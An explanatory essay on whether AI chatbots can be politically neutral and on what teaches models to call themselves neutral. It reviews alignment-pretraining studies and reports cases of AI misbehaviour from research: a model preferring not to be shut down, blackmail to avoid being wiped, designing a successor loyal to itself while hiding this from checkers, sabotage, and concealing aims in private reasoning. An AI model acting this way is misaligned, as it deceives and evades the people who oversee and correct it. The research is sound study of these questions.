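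Iwasa reads Raz as holding that a state can neither achieve neutrality between ideas of the good life nor approximate it. This is in some tension with how Fisher and colleagues use Raz, but the two may be compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only once people have agreed on a baseline. Agreeing on one is itself a value judgement. *Neutrality, Political* similarly argues that whether neutrality requires neutral reasons or equal effects must depend on the values that made neutrality attractive in the first place.

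Choosing a figure equally far from what each person wants does not solve the problem. If Ruth wants a levy of $200 and Carl wants none, $100 is equally far from both, but a third neighbour who wants exactly $100 gets everything she asked for. Iwasa makes this argument with abstract numbers and points out that an absurdly large figure would be almost equally far from everyone, but that nobody would want it.

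Neutrality can also be unfair. In an example Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to step into a quarrel. The older and stronger child wins whether he stays out or helps both equally. If Ruth is a better writer than Carl, a chatbot that helps them equally will likewise preserve her advantage.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Besides their arguments about tolerance, moderate views and staying silent, Fisher and colleagues give other reasons for calling political neutrality in AI impossible. Cultures disagree about what is neutral, and nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer. The training text and the people who rate answers introduce biases. Because models choose words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

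These reasons differ in strength. Biased data make neutrality hard to reach but not impossible, and randomness is mainly a reason to judge a model by many answers. The argument that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance is harder to answer. Even so, Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share those values.

They propose eight approximations. Four concern a single answer, three concern a system as a whole, and one concerns all the systems on offer.

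| Approximation | What it could mean for the library levy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Ruth gets no help |
| Avoidance | It explains what a levy is | The answer may frustrate her or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It backs the levy and labels its answer as slanted | The slant can still influence her |
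| Uniform neutrality | It gives Ruth and Carl the same answer | The answer may be slanted, and it ignores their circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | It leans Ruth's way with Ruth and Carl's way with Carl | Each hears mostly their own side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | Publishing a slant doesn't remove it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Ruth and Carl choose among chatbots with different slants | They may get contradictory advice, and must know the slants |

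Some ways of approximating neutrality are incompatible. A chatbot can't give Ruth and Carl the same answer and also lean towards each of them. A developer that claims to approximate neutrality therefore tells users little unless it says which approximation it means.

Fisher and colleagues also tested models to see which of the four answer-level approximations they used. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, all released by early 2025 and since superseded. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers. R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of its answers, and Llama did so in about 8%.

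The models differed more on universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude presented several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Whether Claude was more neutral or merely evasive depends on whether these questions have two legitimate sides. The researchers say their choice of the desired response is subjective.

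The percentages are also rough. GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own, and two people who checked small samples found 75% agreement. Setting out several views also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a chatbot can present Carl's case in its weakest form.

### What people ask of judges and mediators

If having values ruled out impartiality, no human being could be impartial either. People call judges impartial without supposing that they have no values. They expect a judge to have no stake in the case, hear both parties, apply the same law to each and give reasons. The law may still favour one side, and the judge may privately dislike that law. Judges sometimes fail to meet even this procedural standard, so it is still useful to call a judge impartial.

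Mediators have a similar ideal. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) quotes a mediator who aims to be "multi-partial", which means "that I favor everyone equally". Stray writes that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and he defines neutrality by how an AI handles disagreement between people with different values.

Stray's proposal is called maximum equal approval. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside others. Among the answers that both sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. Suppose 80% of the levy's supporters and 30% of its opponents approve of one answer, 45% of each side approve of another, and 60% of each side approve of a third. The third is the most neutral. Stray models this on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes so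 that all the main participants accept how their views are presented. He rejects the idea of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind, since it would have to hide good arguments.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray and several colleagues later tested the definition on 20 American issues. They had a model write answers with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of these answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. The answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued only for their own side, so balance lowered approval only a little on average. The drop was larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Some people object to balance itself,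 like the participant who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

This is good evidence that a chatbot can satisfy opposing sides at once. It doesn't show that the answers were true, and the definition still contains value judgements, such as giving each side equal weight regardless of its size or power. Stray and his colleagues defend equal weight partly by arguing that people also dispute which side has more power.

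Somebody must also decide who the sides are and how many there should be. One proposed method guarantees representation to any like-minded group at least as large as the population divided by the number of sides. In the library vote, with three sides, a group needs at least 34 of the 100 residents, so the 25 who favour three-day opening are not guaranteed representation. With four sides, the threshold drops to 25 and they are.

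### Which claims can be true?

A chatbot that settles a dispute cannot truthfully say that it merely combines what people want. It may still be right to make weaker claims, such as that it has no stake in the dispute, is trying to be balanced, or is neutral by a standard it names.

The chatbot could have told Ruth that it had counted households to give each an equal say, and that another method would have reversed its verdict. Carl could then have disputed its reason for counting that way.

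## Does text about AI change how trained models behave?

There is now good evidence that text about AI can shape the models trained on it. This must be possible if a chatbot calls itself neutral because it trained on stories and essays about neutral machines. Researchers have made models much less likely to choose deceptive or power-seeking actions by adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training text. But the results for fiction are mixed, and post-training altered some of the effects in ways that are hard to explain.

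### A prophecy that might fulfil itself

In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published the essay "Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models". An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want. People who worry about this have written a great deal about AIs that lie, seek power and resist being switched off, and models train on what they write. Turner argued that a model that learns to predict such text may become more likely to act like the AIs in it. He wanted developers to test this and, if it proved true, to filter out some of that text or add more text about AIs that behave well.

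The evidence at the time was thin. In one study that Turner discussed, researchers at Anthropic estimated which training documents contributed most to a model's answer that it would rather keep running than be shut down. The top document was a story about HAL 9000. The next was about a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake, and it contains no AI. The model could have learned about self-preservation from either.

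Turner himself calls the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Others doubt it matters much. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to people who told the group to stop discussing AI takeover in case the discussion helped cause one.

The worry about neutral mediators resembles Turner's, except that it concerns flattering text about AI rather than frightening text. Evidence that stories about AI villains affect models is therefore some evidence that stories about impartial AI arbiters would too.

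### From reading about a character to playing it

Under the persona selection model, an assistant's character draws on the AIs in its training text, which explains how text about AI could change a model's behaviour. In the paperclip example from Marks and colleagues, the stock character came with a misleading way of describing itself. The model also planned in its private reasoning not to mention paperclips, then assured the user that it aimed to be "genuinely helpful".

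Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. If nobody prompted them to play a villain, this is better evidence than the original example.

Studies of models' internal workings partly support the account. When a model talks to a user, its representations of chatbots such as Alexa, or of computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active. But the assistant's persona also lies close to the model's representations of helpful human professionals. A model could therefore learn to sound impartial from examples of librarians and human mediators, even without stories about fictional computers such as Multivac.

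A model can infer a character from slight clues. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the AI researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Post-training might supply clues about neutrality in the same way. If a developer rewards careful answers that give both sides, a model trained on text about machines without opinions may take on the character of such a machine without being instructed to.

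Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, including Evans, ran an earlier experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023). They invented seven chatbots and gave each a habit, such as answering in German (Pangolin) or answering incorrectly (Albatross). They then trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on descriptions of these habits without showing it any examples. When a prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English, the model could reply in German.

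Training on 300 identical copies of each description had no clear effect, but training on 300 differently worded versions raised the average score across the seven chatbots from about 2% to 17%. Larger models did better than smaller ones. If pretraining works similarly, a thousand copies of "Franchise" would teach a model less about neutral machines than a thousand reviews, study guides and jokes that express the idea in different words.

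Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, but they were much worse at behaving that way themselves. The hypothesis about neutrality predicts this gap, because a model can say "I have no values" just by repeating a description, but it has to act on the description to treat Ruth and Carl equally.

Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when sources disagree. They invented two news outlets that described the same chatbots differently, then added unattributed descriptions that usually agreed with one of the outlets. When the descriptions agreed with that outlet 75% of the time, the model gave its version in 92% of new cases. A model might similarly discount press releases about incorruptible AI if the rest of its training text contradicts them. However, this experiment tested only whether the model could recall the more reliable outlet's description, and early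 attempts to test whether the model would act on that description were inconclusive.

In a last experiment, they rewarded a smaller model, playing Pangolin, for its film reviews. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point and a review in German earned another 10, though the prompt was in English and never mentioned German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time, while an otherwise similar model that had not seen them never found the bonus. The first model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

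Portrayals of AI as neutral could affect a commercial chatbot in a similar way. If the people who rate its answers like to hear that it has no opinions, a model that has read about such machines may say this early in post-training, be rewarded for it, and then say it everywhere. Post-training would have reinforced an idea the model learned from the portrayals, but an outsider looking at the finished chatbot would probably attribute the behaviour entirely to post-training.

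### Good and bad examples in pretraining

Berglund and colleagues trained models on their descriptions after pretraining had finished. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by commercial standards. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages.

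The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they removed every document that matched a blocklist of AI-related terms and names of fictional machines such as HAL. This took out about 9% of the main collection, surely far more than just the documents about neutral mediators. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs facing a temptation and behaving well, while the other's showed AIs giving in. These documents took forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries.

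The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new model loyal to the developers' goals, or to its own goals while hiding this from the people who check. The misaligned option always benefited the AI in some way, such as by giving it power or helping it survive. For each of 2,671 scenarios, the researchers had produced thousands of matching synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether what the models learned carried over to new situations.

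The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. It also includes two models trained on the synthetic documents only in a short final stretch of pretraining.

| Training text | Matched scenarios | New scenarios | Matched scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
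| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned option 50% of the time. Before post-training, the ordinary model and the model given bad examples throughout training both showed little preference on average. Good examples produced a strong preference for the aligned option, which carried over to scenarios for which nobody had written documents. Bad examples spread through training had little effect, and none on new scenarios. Bad examples added at the end led the model to choose the misaligned option well over 50% of the time.

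The result for the filtered model may be the most relevant to novels and essays, because it concerns text that people had actually published. Removing writing about AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so the usual mixture of such writing seems to make models somewhat more misaligned. The filtered model's answers on personality tests were also closer to random, perhaps because it had learned little about what an AI is like. But the filter removed news, safety research and science fiction together, and presumably portrayals of neutral mediators with them, so the experiment can't show which kind of text was responsible.

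### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The model that had trained on good examples throughout still did better, choosing the misaligned option 13% of the time, against 35% for the ordinary model. When the researchers told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures fell to 9% and 34%.

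Bad examples also seemed to help. After post-training, the model that had trained on them throughout chose the misaligned option only 27% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter made a related argument against filtering, that a model that has learned nothing about gaming its training is less able to correct itself if it happens to find a way to do so. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI.

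This explanation may be right, but it is incomplete, because the effects of bad examples did last through post-training when the examples came at the end of pretraining. The odd result may also be due to chance. Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each model only once, and a second run might have given a different result.

Some details of *Alignment Pretraining* have changed since its December 2025 draft. In that draft, the researchers added the bad examples only in the later part of training, and the resulting model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training (60% against 46%), which fits the later finding that timing matters. The draft also reported that a little unrelated training could undo the benefits of post-training. After trying this with far more data, the researchers said they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim.

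If the odd result is real, a model trained on many stories about machines that falsely claim to be impartial might be easier to train out of making such claims. "The Evitable Conflict" would then be useful training text.

It is hard to say how large these effects would be in a commercial chatbot. The safety examples in this post-training mostly dealt with dangerous or abusive requests rather than deception or power-seeking, so they did little to directly train the behaviour that the scenarios measured. A developer that wants political balance can train for it directly, which might overwrite or reinforce whatever the model learned in pretraining.

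Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that had more post-training. It chose the misaligned option 15% of the time without their added documents. Its pretraining was different too, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that other methods can have a similar effect.

### Do stories have the same effect?

About a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA were fiction, according to an analysis cited in Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). Roland and So also compared two versions of BERT, a small Google model from 2018, one of which had trained on novels as well as Wikipedia. They found that the novels affected how the model made up characters, but they did not study AI characters or how a model describes itself.

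Tice and colleagues tested two collections of fiction about good AIs, adding each to a model late in its training. One consisted of out-of-copyright books with a kindly AI written into them, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained shorter stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents. The stories about the virtuous being helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was that being. Perhaps the model had learned that this character was good without learning anything about AIs in general.

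Anthropic had more success when it tried to stop Claude from resorting to blackmail in a fictional test (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In the test, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models, from 2025, sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training was mostly to blame. It had consisted largely of ordinary chats and hadn't covered situations like this one, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a similar test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is consistent with the model falling back on patterns from its pretraining text whenever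 it isn't playing the character that Anthropic trained.

Training first on a modest set of stories, about 14 million tokens, in which AIs follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Then adding about 12,000 stories to a larger set of documents about the constitution cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. A large set of documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate check on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a further round of training for harmlessness.

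Story length may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. The rewritten books in Tice and colleagues' experiment averaged nearly 170,000 tokens, most of them spent on plot, scenery and other people. The stories about the virtuous being averaged about 12,000. Anthropic's stories averaged about 2,500, and their narration focused on what the AI was thinking and why it acted as it did. Anthropic used far less fiction in total, but a much larger share of it was about the AI.

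The models differed as well. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but they are almost certainly much larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models are better at acting on descriptions, so a large model may be able to apply a story about a difficult conversation to a case of blackmail when a small one can't. Anthropic also mixed its 12,000 stories with documents that stated the principles outright, so the stories may have worked by illustrating those principles. This can't be the full explanation, because the first set of stories worked without such documents.

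Fiction also faced a harder comparison in one study than in the other. Tice and colleagues compared their stories with documents they had written to match the test scenarios, which gave the documents a large advantage. Anthropic measured what stories added to documents that didn't mention the test. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why their stories worked. They tried to portray psychologically healthy AIs that, for example, set boundaries and handled criticism calmly, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

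The famous stories about neutral machines look more like the fiction that failed to change models' behaviour. "Franchise" is mostly about Norman Muller and his family, and Multivac hardly appears. Banks's novels are long and full of other characters' adventures. Plot summaries, essays and press releases are shorter and, like the targeted documents, devote more of their text to what the AI is like. If neutral-mediator portrayals affect models, the stories themselves may matter less than what people write about them.

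### Would text about neutral machines work the same way?

None of these experiments measured neutrality, but Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test before post-training. They found minimal differences on the Big Five traits, which include agreeableness and openness. Good examples lowered the scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the effect on such traits.

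Models therefore seem to learn fairly specific lessons from text about AI. This isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, since the synthetic documents weren't about agreeableness, whereas neutral-mediator portrayals are about neutrality. But it suggests that a story about an AI settling a trade dispute may have little effect on how a chatbot answers a question about abortion.

It is also unclear how much the training changed what models do, rather than what they say they would do. Choosing between two options in an imagined scenario is closer to making a claim than to acting, and Tice and colleagues described their results as "self-report" in their draft. Anthropic's blackmail test is better evidence of how models act, because the model had to decide which emails to send, even though the office was imaginary. Text did change behaviour in that test, and models that could recall more of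 the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they weren't merely reciting it. This favours the optimistic view that portrayals of fair AIs could make models fairer.

However, Anthropic's stories included the AI's reasons, and many neutral-mediator portrayals don't. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons made a large difference in a related experiment, which used example conversations instead of stories. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a temptation only cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on similar examples in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values cut it to about 3%.

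A press release that promises an incorruptible minister doesn't explain how the minister would judge a hard case, and "Franchise" doesn't explain how Multivac weighs one voter's wishes against another's. A model trained mainly on such text might learn to announce its impartiality without learning how an impartial mediator decides. Texts that show a mediator hearing both sides and explaining the result should do more to improve a model's conduct. If this guess is correct, the optimistic and pessimistic views could both be right, but about different texts.

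A model can also learn something about AIs without applying it to itself. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered questions about beliefs and values differently depending on whether Anthropic asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A chatbot might likewise say that AI mediators are impartial without saying that it is impartial itself, and only the second statement would be a neutrality claim. Researchers measuring the effect of the portrayals should ask both questions.

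Another problem is that nobody knows whether portrayals of neutral mediators are common enough in training text to have any effect. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues. If portrayals of neutral mediators made up 0.01%, they would be a hundred times rarer, and unlike the synthetic documents they would disagree about whether the AI is really neutral. The filtering experiment shows that naturally occurring text can affect behaviour, but it removed almost everything about AI at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of these portrayals.

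The portrayals may have the most influence when a model plays a character that its developer didn't train. A company might set up a chatbot as a mediator, give it a new name and tell it to be impartial. If this has the same effect as renaming Claude in Anthropic's test, the model will draw less on the character its developer designed and more on portrayals of neutral machines in its training text. Ruth and Carl would then hear the strongest claims of neutrality from a chatbot they had gone to because they wanted a neutral party.

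## What else could teach a model to call itself neutral?

A chatbot that tells Ruth it has no stake in the library levy may have learned to say so from something other than "Franchise" or summaries of it. Its developer may have trained it to talk that way, perhaps under pressure from the government. It may be copying older chatbots, or human professionals who keep their opinions to themselves at work. Or the people who rated its answers may have liked how it sounded. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

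### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes two kinds of rules for Claude. It uses the constitution in training, and it begins every conversation in its app with instructions called the system prompt.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political topics by default, and to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". The word "rightly" means that the reputation must be deserved. Most of the detail concerns conduct, such as using neutral terms and giving balanced information. An earlier list from Anthropic also includes being able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

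None of this requires Claude to say it has no opinions. The constitution calls for "professional reticence" about "its own personal opinions" on subjects like abortion, which implies that it may have some. Claude can keep an opinion private, but it must not create a false impression of itself. If Claude has political leanings, telling Ruth "I have no values" would break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also admits that its own approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical views.

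The April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, also lets Claude keep its political opinions to itself, as a person might at work, but adds that it "doesn't need to deny" having them. The idea that Claude may have its own opinions dates back to at least March 2024, when a prompt quoted by Willison (2024) told Claude to help people express widely held views "even if it personally disagrees" with them.

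The prompts contain one line that sounds like a neutrality claim: Claude "can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively". The line was still there in September, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It opens the part about refusing requests, so Anthropic probably wrote it to discourage needless refusals, but a model could easily repeat it when a user asks about its politics.

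A prompt from July 2026 covers a dispute in which Anthropic had a stake. The company had suspended two models from 12 June to 1 July because of US export controls. Anthropic told Claude to treat the controls like any other political topic, giving "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions", and to refer users to the company's statement for more. Users who read that statement get more of one party's account. Claude may still describe the controls fairly, but it shouldn't claim to be a disinterested source.

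The Model Spec is OpenAI's rulebook. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an early 2025 edition, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are defaults that users can override. The first requires more than even-handedness, because the model must adopt a standpoint that OpenAI calls objective, and a model that has learned to do so might naturally describe itself as objective. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* is sceptical of the approach and calls OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

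In March 2026 OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This is closer to the machines of fiction than anything in Anthropic's rules, because it describes a system that serves other people's aims and is not supposed to pursue the company's goal on its own. But a chain of command determines whose wishes come first, and OpenAI defends the arrangement by appealing to "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", which are values. A model trained this way could truthfully tell Ruth that it follows instructions, but not that no values are involved.

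Developers also train models on how to describe themselves. Anthropic's 2024 account of how it shapes Claude's character lists traits written in the first person, such as "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, later training rewarded answers that Anthropic considers neutral, so that nobody would take Claude for a conservative or a liberal. A model trained this way could learn to make modest claims of neutrality even without novels that portray AI as neutral.

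The stronger claims are harder to explain this way, at least for Claude. According to the 2024 account, Anthropic considered training models to say that they have no opinions on political questions and decided against it. The company reasoned that models pick up biases and opinions during training, so this would teach them to seem more objective than they are, which is almost exactly what overclaiming neutrality means. If Claude tells someone that it has no political opinions, the cause is probably something in its training other than its written rules.

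The claim of neutrality could also come from another company. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a new name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", the constitution's example. A mediation service could tell Aria to introduce itself as a neutral third party. Anthropic forbids businesses from having Claude deceive users in ways that could harm them, but Ruth and Carl couldn't read Aria's instructions.

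Anthropic says that putting its political instructions in the system prompt is not foolproof but can make a "substantial difference", according to Briefly's *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. OpenAI reports in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the rules much better than its best system of the previous May, and credits most of the gain to better training rather than to changes in the rules. Both companies were evaluating their own models, but it would be surprising if direct training had no effect.

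Outsiders can easily test whether a system prompt causes a model to claim neutrality. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its apps but not to its API, so anyone can use the API to ask a model the same question with and without the prompt. A claim that appears only with the prompt comes from the prompt, while one that appears both ways must have been learned in training. The apps are less useful for this test because they contain instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, as Willison found when he asked Claude about a rule missing from the public version (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026).

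### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and states that models shall be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

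The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it easier to train one model for everybody. The order also gives every such developer a reason to advertise its neutrality.

The timing fits, since OpenAI published a method for measuring political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic published its own in November. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI's method counts it as bias when a model acts as if it had political opinions of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was having to prove its neutrality and answer what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. The Decoder points to training material about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" and concludes that Anthropic was bringing Claude into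 line with political demands, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the order.

Still, the order can't be where the idea came from. Claude's instructions to present several perspectives go back to 2024, and OpenAI was worrying about its wording months before the July 2025 order. That January, it removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, a change a spokesperson described as streamlining, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The order more likely strengthened a habit developers already had.

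The requirement might even reduce overclaiming in some cases. Companies can meet part of it by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results, and a developer that publishes a model's slant could train the model to mention that slant. But scoring a model down for expressing opinions may teach it to deny having any, since a denial is an easy way to avoid expressing one. Whether this happens depends on how the developer scores denials.

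The order is also a text about AI that future models will probably train on, because journalists and lawyers have quoted it widely. It declares that language models shall be neutral tools. If that declaration affects those models, the government will have influenced them in much the way the hypothesis says fiction and advocacy do, and it will be hard to tell which explanation was right.

### Copying older chatbots

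Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users often got answers that began with some version of "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions". They posted many of these conversations online, sometimes to complain about them or make fun of them. Developers collect training text from the web, so a new model can learn that an AI says this when somebody asks for its opinion.

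The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes a broader argument of this kind in the essay "the void" (2025). The essay argues that developers invented the AI assistant as a character before any existed, and that their thin description left most of its personality for the model to fill in. Once ChatGPT was famous, the web was full of examples that later models could learn from instead. On this view, an accident of wording in one early product could persist for years in other companies' models, even if those companies never wanted it.

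Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. If a model can pick up another chatbot's identity, it can surely pick up a stock phrase about being neutral. But this example doesn't show how V3 learned the name. It could have come from ordinary web pages, or DeepSeek could have trained V3 directly on ChatGPT's answers.

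Nobody appears to have measured how much these transcripts contribute to neutrality claims, but the number that concern politics can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Among American users, about 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and in about 0.01% the user asked Claude whom or what to vote for. A public collection of a million conversations with the same mix would contain about 57,500 on these subjects, but only about 100 requests for voting advice.

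Many disclaimers about opinions are therefore probably answers to other questions, such as which film the chatbot likes best. A model might learn the disclaimer from questions about films and repeat it when asked about taxes. But Tice and colleagues' results suggest that models learn fairly specific lessons from text about AI, so the disclaimer may not carry over.

Copying disclaimers from training text explains, at least as well as the portrayals do, why a model might call itself neutral without acting neutrally. When Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, it acted on them only after training on hundreds of differently worded versions. Disclaimers about opinions mostly use the same few words, so a model that trains on thousands of them should become good at reciting the phrase, but there is little reason to expect it to treat Ruth and Carl any more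 equally.

Copying earlier chatbots can't explain why the first ones called themselves neutral. Their developers may have trained them to, or the models may have drawn on older writing about machines. The portrayals could therefore have had their main effect once, around 2022, with later models learning the habit from chatbot transcripts. In that case, removing the novels and essays from a training set today would change very little, even though they started the habit.

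Newer text can also discourage a model from calling itself neutral. Anthropic's constitution and a great deal of commentary on it are on the web, so models from other developers can now learn that an AI may have opinions and keep them to itself.

### Borrowing from human professionals

Many people have to sound neutral in their work. Mediators tell both parties that they are not there to judge, consultants set out options and leave the choice to the client, and encyclopaedia writers describe disputes without taking sides.

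Evidence from models' internal states suggests that chatbots borrow from such professionals. While a model writes, its internal state is a long list of numbers that changes with the character it is playing. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a direction in these numbers linked to the default assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it is linked to helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly out of professionals the model could already imitate, which fits the persona selection model.

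Developers encourage the resemblance. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do".

Professionals usually make weaker claims to neutrality than chatbots do. A mediator who doesn't want to discuss a library levy will say that it isn't her place to comment. She is unlikely to say that she has no opinions about anything, and people wouldn't believe her if she did. If models had learned to call themselves neutral mainly from human professionals, we would expect them mostly to decline to comment. A model that flatly denies having values, on the grounds that it is an AI, is more likely to have learned this from text about machines or from other chatbots.

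The distinction isn't perfect, because some professionals overclaim too. At his 2005 confirmation hearing, John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, compared judges to umpires and said his job was "to call balls and strikes". Many lawyers think this leaves out most of what a Supreme Court justice does. A model could learn from such remarks that people in authority describe hard judgements as mechanical ones.

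Lu and colleagues also found that the assistant's position is somewhat fragile. Users can deliberately push a model away from it, and a model can drift away on its own in certain kinds of ordinary conversation. If a neutral manner depends on the professional character, it may fade during a long and bitter quarrel, when Ruth and Carl would need it most.

### Pleasing the people who rate answers

Raters could reinforce a neutral manner whatever its origin, just as Berglund and colleagues' film reviewer learned to answer in German. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued only for their own side. A developer who averages ratings from both sides will probably reward balance, because one-sided answers lose more approval from opponents than they gain from supporters.

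People tend to think that a chatbot which shares their views is unbiased, as Enríquez and colleagues mention. If a developer's raters mostly agree with one another, they might therefore reward a slanted answer and believe they were rewarding neutrality. The model would then learn the slant together with the impartial tone.

These studies measured approval of whole answers. To find out whether raters reward the claim of neutrality itself, researchers would have to show them the same answer with and without a sentence like "I have no stake in this".

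### Telling the sources apart

The most useful comparison is between finished assistants and base models, which have had pretraining but not post-training. A base model has no settled character to question, so researchers can give it the opening of a conversation in which somebody asks an AI about its politics, and see how it continues.

If a base model wrote AI characters that claim to be neutral, that would be evidence that developers' rules aren't the only source of the claim. It wouldn't show that the portrayals are responsible, because old chatbot transcripts in the training data could have the same effect. Models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are more informative, since its disclaimers can't have influenced them. Comparing models from different developers is of limited help because the companies train on much of the same web text and watch one another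 closely. Similar claims could come from shared novels, shared transcripts or shared commercial interests.

| Possible source | Base models | Finished models | Models from different developers |
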